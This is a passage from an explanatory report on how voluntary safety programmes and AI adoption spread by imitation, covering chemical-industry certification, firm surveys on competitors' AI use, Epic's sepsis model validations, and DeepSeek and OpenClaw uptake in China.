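The chemical association changed its programme too. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that required outside verification. From 2005, independent auditors also had to certify that members met the programme's requirements.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used this change to test whether certification reduced pollution. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. They also used a statistical method intended to correct for companies' choice to join. They found no detectable average effect of certification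 on emissions.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents, one of the outcomes that the emissions data did not cover. It looked for changes in their frequency and severity at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The average effect of certification was again statistically insignificant. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest improvement, so this is weaker evidence against certification than the emissions result.

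Neither result shows that outside checks are useless. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures for setting targets and reviewing progress, but the company can pass with unambitious targets. Certification therefore made it harder for a company to claim a system it did not have, which is one form of decoupling, but did not require the system to produce cleaner air. That may explain why certification made so little difference, although this cannot be confirmed from the averages.

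The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes its members' progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise, along with a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting such pollutants. Neither edition compares members with non-members, so the figures don't show whether the programme made a difference.

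### What carries over to other safety practices

Any voluntary safety practice needs to be evaluated against a comparison group. If incidents are falling across an industry, every member of a safety scheme can report progress even if the scheme does nothing. A buyer shown such figures should ask how similar organizations outside the scheme did over the same period.

The hospital findings apply where a practice needs local adaptation. Suppose a hospital reads that an AI system for sorting emergency patients worked well at another hospital. It should find out whether the other hospital changed the alert settings or hired extra nurses to respond to alerts. If it only buys the system, it cannot expect the same result.

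It is less certain that weak performers will join voluntary schemes in other fields. They have most to gain from joining when outsiders judge an industry as a whole and can't easily tell its members apart. Nash found that US trade associations' environmental codes arose in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A scheme in a similar industry might also attract weak performers, but large, famous chemical companies joined their industry's code too, so membership alone doesn't indicate a bad record.

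The effect sizes are specific to these industries and should not be applied to others. The same is true of the result on certification, because an auditor who tested outcomes or a regulator who punished failure might have changed more. The nuclear industry had a strong regulator and few companies, and those companies faced less competition than chemical makers did. AI developers that write their own safety frameworks compete hard, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to what they would do without a regulator.

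The chemical industry was also unusually easy to check, because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. King and Lenox used ten years of these reports, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

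## Experiments that told firms what their competitors had adopted

Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether firms copy one another, just as King and Lenox needed one to tell whether a safety code worked. Firms can make the same choice without copying. For example, forty accounting firms may all buy the same AI product within six months because the vendor has halved its price, or because they do the same kind of work.

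Researchers can adjust for such causes only if they can measure them. An experiment avoids this problem by telling randomly chosen firms how many competitors have adopted a technology. A price cut, for example, should then affect those firms and the rest about equally, so any difference in their later plans, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the information.

### Robots and AI in Italian firms

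*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run inside the Bank of Italy's annual survey of companies with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the technology questions in early 2025.

Each firm first guessed what share of companies in its sector and size class used AI, robots or both. Nearly all guessed too low. Among firms that received no information, the average guess was about 13%, roughly 25 percentage points below the figure from the previous year's survey. Few firms knew how common adoption was, so seeing many others adopt these technologies was probably not what had led so many Italian firms to adopt them.

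The researchers then told a random half of the firms the figure for companies like theirs. They had calculated it by sorting the previous year's respondents into 22 groups by sector and size and finding the share in each group that used AI or robots or planned to by the end of 2024. The share was 16% for clothing makers with fewer than 50 employees and 58% for larger food companies. Afterwards, all the firms said what they expected competitors to use by 2027 and what they planned to use themselves.

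| | Firms told nothing | Difference among firms told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors using AI or robots by 2027 | 19.3% | +8.1 points |
| Firms planning to use robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Firms planning to use predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points |
| Firms planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the two for AI are not. Plans for robots rose by 11.2 points among the firms that had probably underestimated their competitors most and by 3.4 points among the rest, although chance could explain the difference between the two groups. Cullen and colleagues also estimated that a firm became 0.7 points more likely to plan on using robots for each point it raised its expectation of competitors' adoption. That estimate depends most on the firms whose beliefs had been least accurate, so it may not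 apply to well-informed firms.

A flaw in the survey complicates these last two results. Most firms could go back and correct their first guess after seeing the answer, and some did. The researchers therefore predicted each firm's original guess from its other characteristics, using data from the firms that never saw the answer. The flaw doesn't affect the differences in the table, which don't depend on the guesses.

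The experiment recorded plans, and a firm that intends to buy robots may later find that it can't afford them. Some managers may also have given the answer they thought the central bank wanted. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since such managers would presumably have raised their stated plans for AI as well.

### Why the response was clearer for robots

More firms already planned to use AI than robots, so the share planning to use AI had less room to rise. Cullen and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. They also point out that most firms with robots used them extensively, while most firms with AI were still experimenting. Among extensive users of robots, the median firm had put 15.5% of its 2024 investment into advanced technologies, compared with 4% among extensive users of AI. A competitor that has rebuilt its production line around robots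 is a greater threat, and stronger evidence that the technology pays, than one whose staff are trying out a chatbot.

The wording may also have mattered, because firms received a single figure for AI and robots together. A metalworking company told that 59% of its peers used AI or robots might well have thought of robots.

AI plans may also have responded without the experiment detecting it. The 90% confidence interval for predictive AI extends to 7.4 points, above the estimated effect for robots. The results are therefore good evidence that competitors' adoption influences plans for robots, but they are inconclusive for AI.

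Among the firms that were told nothing about their competitors, those that expected more competitors to adopt were also more likely to plan on using robots and both kinds of AI. For AI, the experiment detected no effect of these expectations on firms' plans, so a survey alone would have made competitors' influence look more certain. Some of the correlation may reflect firms in similar circumstances making similar plans, or enthusiasts assuming that others share their enthusiasm.

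### Competitors at home and abroad

A second experiment did find an effect on AI plans. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries gave in late 2025 to a survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Half of the firms heard two figures, both about AI alone: the share of similar firms in their own country that had invested in AI by June 2025, and the share in Germany, France and Italy.

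Firms had again guessed too low, by an average of 14 points for their own country and 7 for the three large ones. Those that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% among those that did not. The difference is highly significant and would mean about a fifth more spending on AI if total investment stayed the same.

This result may be compatible with the Italian one. The Italian analysis measured how many firms planned to use AI at all, while the European one measured how much of their investment they planned to put into it. A firm that already planned to use AI could raise the second figure but not the first. The European message also left out robots. Cullen and colleagues mention a third experiment, by Menkhoff, in which information about AI's productivity gains and adoption rates increased German firms' use of AI.

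Baumann and colleagues then separated the effects of the two figures. For each additional percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, the firm raised the share of its own investment going to AI by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no detectable effect, even though firms had revised those expectations too.

Firms might respond only to domestic competitors because they fear losing customers to them, or because they learn more from firms that face similar laws, customers and labour markets. A firm that invests only to avoid falling behind may do so whatever it thinks of the product, so the number of adopters may not show how many firms think well of it.

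Both research teams compared markets to try to separate the effects of learning and rivalry. A monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no rival to fear, so rivalry should matter more where many firms compete. In the European data, the response to domestic firms was stronger in less concentrated markets, as rivalry would predict. In Italy, the response for robots was stronger in more concentrated markets, but not significantly so, and Cullen and colleagues took this as a sign that learning played some part. Rivalry may therefore matter more for AI than for robots, but the comparisons are too rough to be conclusive. The European message described the other firms as "potential competitors", which may have made managers think about rivalry.

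### Watching choices and watching results

In both experiments, firms learned how many others had adopted a technology but not how it had worked for those adopters. Outside experiments, firms can sometimes see both. When online shopping appeared, traditional retailers had to decide whether to sell online too, and researchers traced those decisions at 387 listed companies between 1995 and 2018.

To reduce the problem of shared causes, the researchers used the partial overlap between retailers' peer groups. Suppose retailer A watches B, while B also watches C, which A ignores. If C goes online and B follows, B's move has a source outside the group A watches. If A then goes online too, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation than a cause shared by A and B. The method works less well if a common cause, such as cheaper internet access, affected all three.

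Until 2001, retailers responded both to whether their peers had gone online and to how those peers had fared. From 2002, they still responded to their peers' results, but whether a peer had gone online no longer had a clear influence. The cascade model predicts this kind of correction when outcomes become visible.

The correction was selective, however, because retailers followed the choices of both similar companies and top performers but responded only to the top performers' results. If an ordinary retailer failed online, others like it apparently took little notice, even though its experience may have been their most relevant evidence. Results may be harder for buyers of AI to find, because a company whose AI system leaks customer data has reasons to keep quiet, whereas listed retailers publish accounts.

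Firms may also copy competitors' use of AI because they don't yet know what to use it for. They can learn of a use from a competitor's project even if the project fails. Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2023), in *How uncertainty shapes herding in the corporate use of artificial intelligence technology*, considered this uncertainty about uses particularly important, and criticized earlier models of how technologies spread for often ignoring uncertainty, competition or both. In a 2024 follow-up on large firms worldwide, Ameye and colleagues found that competition influenced experimenting with AI and scaling it up unequally.

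*AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied herding by measuring how closely firms matched their peers in AI skills, using both the skills firms asked for in job advertisements and those employees listed in their profiles. Firms whose advertisements matched their peers' attracted more capital, provided they also had strong technical staff and were close to centres of AI expertise. Matching peers in the skills employees already had did not attract more capital. Investors seem to have rewarded firms' stated plans, much as observers admired companies for using popular management techniques that did not improve their performance.

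The size of the effect is doubtful. Masi and colleagues put the gain at about $630,000 for a firm that normally attracts $1 million in equity a year. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from largely the same team, reports a gain of the same size but bases it on employee profiles, a measure that showed no benefit in Masi and colleagues' version. Two banks may also advertise for the same skills because they need the same work done, so resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

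### Engineers who saw colleagues using a coding agent

Imitation continues inside an organization after it buys a tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed software engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026 to see who started using Copilot CLI, an AI agent that engineers direct by typing commands. Company records showed which engineers could use the tool, which did, and which of each engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks.

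The strongest predictor of first use was the behaviour of colleagues who reported to the same manager's manager. If more than a quarter of them had used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher than if none had. For example, a 5% chance would become about 14%. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used the tool, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the engineer's regular code-review partners had used it.

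These associations were mostly weaker for continued use, which the researchers defined as using the tool on at least five of the first fourteen days. The figure for colleagues under the same senior manager fell from 216% to 66%, and the figure for managers fell from 82% to 22%. One explanation is that engineers who have tried a tool have their own evidence and rely less on what others do. Engineers who had often used an earlier AI assistant were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they could go back to the earlier one.

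Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers within the same week and division and adjusted for seniority and earlier coding activity, but they acknowledge they cannot separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to work together. If a team's work suits the tool, many of its members will use it even if they don't copy each other. The summary's claim that first use "spread primarily through social networks" is therefore stronger than the design allows. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

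Even if colleagues did influence one another, the records don't show why. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), the psychologist Cat Hicks says that adoption figures look identical in the short term whether engineers see colleagues enjoying a tool and feel safe to learn, or fear looking foolish or angering the boss.

### Whether the copied choice was a good one

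Of these studies of AI adoption, the Microsoft study came closest to measuring whether the technology helped. Engineers who started using command-line agents completed about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) than a statistical model predicted they would have completed without the agents. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that this count rewards small, frequent changes and may miss declines in quality. It also doesn't measure how many security flaws the extra code contained. Michaela Greiler, a software engineering researcher whom LeadDev interviewed, worries that engineers now approve AI-written changes after only a cursory look.

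Both teams that ran experiments on firms suggest that governments could speed up adoption by telling firms how many of their peers have adopted, although neither experiment measured quality or safety. That would help if firms are missing out on something useful, but the figures contain less evidence than a manager might suppose. The Italian figures included firms that were only experimenting or had only planned to start. The European figures came from groups of 56 respondents on average, and the smallest group had three. Baumann and colleagues showed that such figures can change investment plans even though they include no test results.

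A further experiment could give some firms only the number of adopters and others the adopters' test results as well, including the bad ones. If unfavourable results led firms to scale back their adoption plans despite a high number of adopters, publishing test results would be a promising way to correct mistaken herding. If firms went ahead anyway, their motive would more likely be rivalry or fear of differing from other firms.

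## A sepsis prediction model in hundreds of US hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers at one of them found in 2021 that it performed much worse than its vendor had reported. The hospitals' response is a rough test of whether bad results can undo widespread adoption, though it was not an experiment, because nobody assigned the news at random.

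The vendor, Epic Systems, sells the software hospitals use to keep patient records. The model runs inside that software and scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable.

### What buyers could see

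Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model with data from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic's information sheet listed the model's accuracy as between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A careful buyer in 2020 could have found little independent evidence on the sepsis model beyond one modest endorsement. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), a preprint, found that the model predicted sepsis "moderately accurately" in a five-hospital system, and better than the warning score already in use there. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched medical journals from 2018 onwards for external validations, meaning tests by people independent of the developer on data that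 was also independent. The earliest one they included for the sepsis model dates from 2021.

Hospitals also had reasons to adopt the model that were unrelated to its accuracy. Federal agencies judged them on sepsis care, and switching on a model inside software they already owned took little work. An investigation by the health news site STAT found that Epic paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

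### The Michigan test

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee overseeing machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a licence for the sepsis model. The role made him curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. His team's study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations.

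The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

The team also assessed the effect of alerting staff whenever the score reached 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model would have flagged 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. An alert was about twice as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, so it was weaker evidence than a single firm's test in the invoice software example.

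Epic objected that the threshold was too low. The company says in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that each hospital must tune the model for its own staff. But a higher threshold would have missed more cases, and the AUC takes every possible threshold into account, so tuning the threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

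Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly. This was a real benefit, because a warning matters most for these patients, but the model flagged 38 hospitalizations for every such patient.

The gap came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

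Epic could therefore have reported its figures honestly and still misled buyers, which is one way assurance laundering can begin. A hospital would naturally assume the figures measured how well the model would warn its staff, but they measured how well the scores predicted something clinicians had already recognized.

### Whether the model was following the doctors

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order itself may raise the patient's score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

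| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalizations, so before treatment began, an alert was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Some of the decline may have occurred because records contain less information early in a stay, but that is when a warning would be useful. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

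The model's alerts were therefore partly copies of doctors' own judgments. A nurse who sees an alert shortly after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may take it as a second opinion. But the alert partly reflects the doctor's suspicion, so the order and the alert together may be little more evidence of sepsis than the order alone.

### Results from other hospitals

A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022 found that the model fell short of Epic's range at all nine hospitals studied, which suggests that its result at Michigan wasn't just because sepsis was unusually hard to predict there. The hospital-level results, which Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis,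 more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

When Patel and colleagues combined the published tests of the sepsis model, its AUC was 0.65. They also checked Epic's other models. Independent tests of its end-of-life model gave an AUC of 0.76, well below the 0.89 Epic had reported, but tests of a model that predicts whether patients will deteriorate gave 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. Buyers therefore can't correct for a vendor's optimism by subtracting the same amount from every figure.

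Some evidence favoured the model. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned patients to ordinary sepsis care or to care in which staff also saw the model's warnings. Epic's nursing director says in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that the approach worked well enough for MetroHealth to end the trial early and turn the warnings on for everyone. The trial tested the warnings together with a team-based response, so it does not show how much the model would achieve elsewhere.

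Epic also said that after Prisma Health, in South Carolina, began using the model, its deaths from sepsis fell by 22%. Like the emissions figures from Responsible Care, this is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group.

The results from Michigan and MetroHealth may both be right. In later data, sepsis was almost three times as common among Michigan's patients as among MetroHealth's, and the nine-hospital study suggests the model works better where sepsis is rarer. A hospital could therefore have kept the model after 2021 without ignoring the evidence.

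### What Epic and the hospitals did next

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported on company documents that recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before using it on patients.

Some hospitals turned the alerts off and some doctors learned to ignore them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026), but nobody seems to have counted how many. Epic figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) show that 125 healthcare organizations were using the first version of the model and 78 the second in May 2025. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the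 second, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

There is no comparable count from 2021, so use may have dipped in between. But four years after the Michigan study, over a hundred organizations were still using the version it had criticized. Michigan itself used that version for live alerts until it switched to the new one in November 2024.

The new version is more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at Michigan, MetroHealth and two other health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It was still fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores recorded before clinicians recognized sepsis.

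False alarms remained a problem. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch that share of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had far too many alerts or too few. The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the alerts were live and could have prompted the antibiotic orders and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

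This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up. But the first multicentre external validation of the new version appeared more than three years after the release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Their confidence was largely justified, though most had adopted the model before published tests could confirm that.

Some large health systems did test the model before deciding whether to use it. Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, ran the new version for nearly six months without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis.

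NewYork-Presbyterian studied Epic's scores on 85,160 of its own patient encounters while deciding whether to use the scores for alerts. The study, *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), showed that when staff have limited time to respond, a model with a higher AUC can produce worse results than one with a lower AUC. Even an accurate AUC from another hospital may therefore not be enough to decide which model to buy.

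### Why bad news did not reverse adoption

Epic's model remained in use at hundreds of hospitals after the Michigan study, which should have been enough to break a fragile cascade. The study was public, came from a respected user of the product, and was much larger than anything most hospitals could have done themselves. The model's continued use counts against the prediction that cascades are fragile, but only if hospitals had adopted it because others had. Nobody has published a record of when and why each hospital adopted the model, and there are other explanations for why hospitals kept using it.

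Bundling is probably the most important reason the model spread. A hospital chooses a record system for billing, prescriptions and much else, and the sepsis model comes with it, so the hospital's use of the model may be almost no evidence of what it thinks of the model. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found in a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals that 74% of those using predictive AI got at least some of it from their record vendor. Hospitals with Epic's records were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals with other vendors. Bundling would produce this pattern, but Epic's customers may also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

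Switching costs reinforce this. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2019) judged that hospitals were unlikely to change record vendors soon because switching is so complex and expensive. Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026), in *A problem of Epic proportion*, argue that these costs also keep out smaller companies with promising technology.

But switching costs alone don't explain why a hospital would keep a poor model, since it can turn off one alert without replacing its record system. They better explain why it would wait for Epic's next version instead of buying a rival's. Hospitals may not have wanted to drop the alerts because international guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. Wong and colleagues explain that the hospitals in the 2026 validation could not run the old and new versions silently side by side because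 they depended on the alerts for patient care.

The correction therefore came mainly through the vendor. Researchers published bad results, Epic rebuilt the model, and many of its customers moved to the new version. The correction helped patients at those hospitals, but it was slow and depended on Epic's willingness to respond. The case is weak evidence against the claim that cascades are fragile, and better evidence that a negative test has limited effect on the use of a product that buyers did not choose for its test results.

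### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients

Because the model's accuracy varied so much between hospitals, local testing matters even when good published tests exist. The best national figures come from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, who analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. The hospitals that used predictive models reported what they had done for most or all of them:

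| Check on the hospital's own data | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 66% |
| Tested for bias | 53% |
| Monitored after deployment | 53% |
| All three | 47% |
| None of the three | 33% |

A survey from the year before found that independent hospitals did less local testing than hospitals in larger systems. This fits the sepsis case, where the published tests came mostly from large academic systems with their own data specialists. A hospital already running the model has the scores in its records, so the main obstacle to testing it may be finding someone who can analyse them properly.

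The hospitals that tested most thoroughly adopted generative AI later than some that tested less. Among hospitals that did only one of the three checks, 61% were already using generative AI within their record systems, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals were able to adopt the technology but wanted stronger evidence first. Well-informed latecomers can correct a cascade, but only if other hospitals can see what they decided or found.

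Everson and colleagues think imitation probably helped drive the rapid uptake, although the survey did not measure it. Richwine and colleagues report that the share of hospitals using generative AI within their record systems had risen from 32% to 61% by 2025. Their analysis covers which tools hospitals used and who supplied them, but not whether local testing kept pace.

The figures on testing may also overstate how well hospitals test their models. Hospitals reported on themselves, and the survey asked whether they had tested their models but not how. A hospital like Michigan could have tested the first sepsis model using scores from patients' whole stays and truthfully reported that it had checked the model's accuracy on its own patients. It would have found an AUC of 0.87 and concluded that the model was even better than Epic claimed.

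## DeepSeek and OpenClaw in Chinese hospitals and state bodies

Epic's sepsis model reached US hospitals over several years, inside software they had already bought. In China, two AI products each spread within weeks. In early 2025, hospitals and local governments installed language models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company. A year later, individuals, companies and government offices adopted OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a computer for its user. Researchers writing in medical journals questioned the rush to install DeepSeek's models. Within days of OpenClaw's surge in popularity, officials told banks and government agencies to restrict it.

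### DeepSeek in the top 100 hospitals

Anyone could download DeepSeek's model, modify it and use it commercially without paying for a licence. A hospital could therefore run it on its own computers and keep patient records in the building.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and official social media accounts of the top 100 hospitals in a Chinese national ranking. By late June 2025, 48 had announced 58 DeepSeek deployments in total. The first came on 10 February, less than four weeks after DeepSeek's release date as given in the review. Within a month there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals.

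Many of these systems had serious clinical uses. Hospitals intended 60% of them to help with diagnosis and 40% to recommend treatments or drugs. Yet more than half of the announcements did not give the version of the model, and few included much about testing:

| What the hospital disclosed | Share of 58 deployments |
|---|---|
| That it tested the system before deployment | 36% |
| Results of a test | 22% |
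| Risks and ways to reduce them | 9% |
| Details of how it carried out the evaluation | 0% |

Without those details, even an impressive result is hard to interpret. Hospitals reported diagnostic accuracy of 90% to 100%. The 100% figure was for negative pathology slides, so a system that called every slide negative would get the same score.

The 36% is a minimum because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, some hospitals may have tested their systems without announcing it. It can't be compared with the 66% of US hospitals that reported testing their predictive models for accuracy, because that figure comes from a survey that asked hospitals directly. Jiang and colleagues still believe that most hospitals did no comprehensive assessment, because they had so little time. A few weeks might be enough to check whether a model summarizes records correctly, but not to find out whether patients do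 better when their doctors consult it.

Other hospitals deciding whether to follow could not learn from an unpublished test anyway.

### Studies that came after the installations

Published research could not have guided the early adopters. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek's performance on clinical cases. The first appeared on 28 February, only one more came out before April, and 20 were published after May. None of the 27 tested a system that one of the hospitals had installed.

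Most of the studies used simulated cases, and the median study had only 21 cases, so one wrong answer would change the measured accuracy by almost five percentage points. DeepSeek's diagnoses matched known answers 62% to 89% of the time. When experts judged its treatment recommendations, its accuracy was 64% to 87%, while hospitals reported 85% to 95%. The hospitals may have used easier cases, adapted the model to their own work or published only their best results. Warnings about inappropriate recommendations appeared in 13 of the 27 studies and one of the 58 hospital disclosures.

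Some early publications treated adoption itself as good news. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, a letter to a medical journal, called the deployments a new milestone and credited DeepSeek's systems with a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of following up patients. The Wire China reports a similar claim by a hospital in Xuzhou, which said that robots calling patients had cut seven hours of work to ten minutes, a 42-fold saving. If the letter's figure came from that hospital, an unchecked claim from an announcement was presented as a result in a journal, which would be a case of assurance laundering. The figure may be correct, but it measures the speed of follow-up and is not evidence that a model diagnoses well.

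More research followed, but much of it was weak. In *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 353 studies published by the end of November 2025. They rated two-thirds as low quality and 7% as high quality, and found no randomized trials that measured patient outcomes. DeepSeek often performed about as well as commercial rivals in these studies, so the hospitals may have chosen a good model, but they chose it before there was much evidence either way.

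### Whether criticism slowed the spread

The best-known criticism was a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, which called the adoption of DeepSeek in hospitals "too fast, too soon". *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (Shen, 2025) reports the commentary's warning that the model could produce plausible but false answers and that doctors might come to rely on them. More careful doctors would have to check those answers while patients waited. The commentary also questioned the benefit of running the model locally, which keeps data in the hospital but makes the hospital responsible for security. Many hospitals are poorly equipped for that.

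Shen reports that at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March 2025. The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics that had deployed it by May. The counts may have used different definitions, but they give no sign that adoption had stopped.

Adoption did slow at the top hospitals. Jiang and colleagues found 37 deployments in the first month but only 21 more over the next three and a half months. But the commentary cannot have started the slowdown, which began before it appeared in April. The most enthusiastic hospitals had probably already installed the model.

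Practical problems may have mattered more, at least among state buyers. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarizes a Chinese report on the market for "all-in-one machines", computers sold with DeepSeek already installed. State-owned companies and local governments often bought DeepSeek in this form. One salesperson said enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten since April. Among the leading vendors, the reporter found only one repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute.

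According to the report, the first buyers mainly wanted to announce that they had adopted DeepSeek. Vendors advertised projects as soon as they had a deal, then spent months making the system work. Hospital leaders often asked no questions during demonstrations. In large hospitals, the machines might not support enough users at once, while small hospitals had outdated computer systems that were hard to connect.

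These accounts come from people selling one kind of product, and they don't cover hospitals that set up the model themselves. If the accounts are typical, though, many early adopters were decoupling and had little experience to share.

Regulation did little to fill the gap in testing. Jiang and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply mainly to the companies that supply models and place few requirements on the hospitals that adapt and use them. In China Daily's *Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven* (2026), Wu You of Tsinghua University argues that oversight of medical AI in high-risk settings must continue after approval. Wu and colleagues followed doctors at two Beijing hospitals who used AI to read lung scans, and found that junior doctors relied on its suggestions more than senior ones did. This sometimes led to more false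 positives and slower reports at first. A hospital that copies another's choice of tool could therefore get worse results if more of its doctors are junior.

### How OpenClaw works and why it spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw and released it in November 2025. It connects the user's files, email, calendar and other programs to a separate AI model, which the user chooses from another company.

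Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to answer routine emails every morning. OpenClaw passes the request to the model, which breaks it into steps and outputs an instruction to open the inbox. OpenClaw opens the inbox and returns the contents, the model drafts a reply, and OpenClaw sends it. These steps repeat, even while the user is away, until the model marks the task as done. The ability to act on the user's accounts makes this kind of agent both useful and dangerous.

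In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw, according to Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*. Chinese users describe running an agent as raising a lobster because of OpenClaw's red lobster logo. Large cloud companies released their own versions, and engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install OpenClaw at a customer's home or office.

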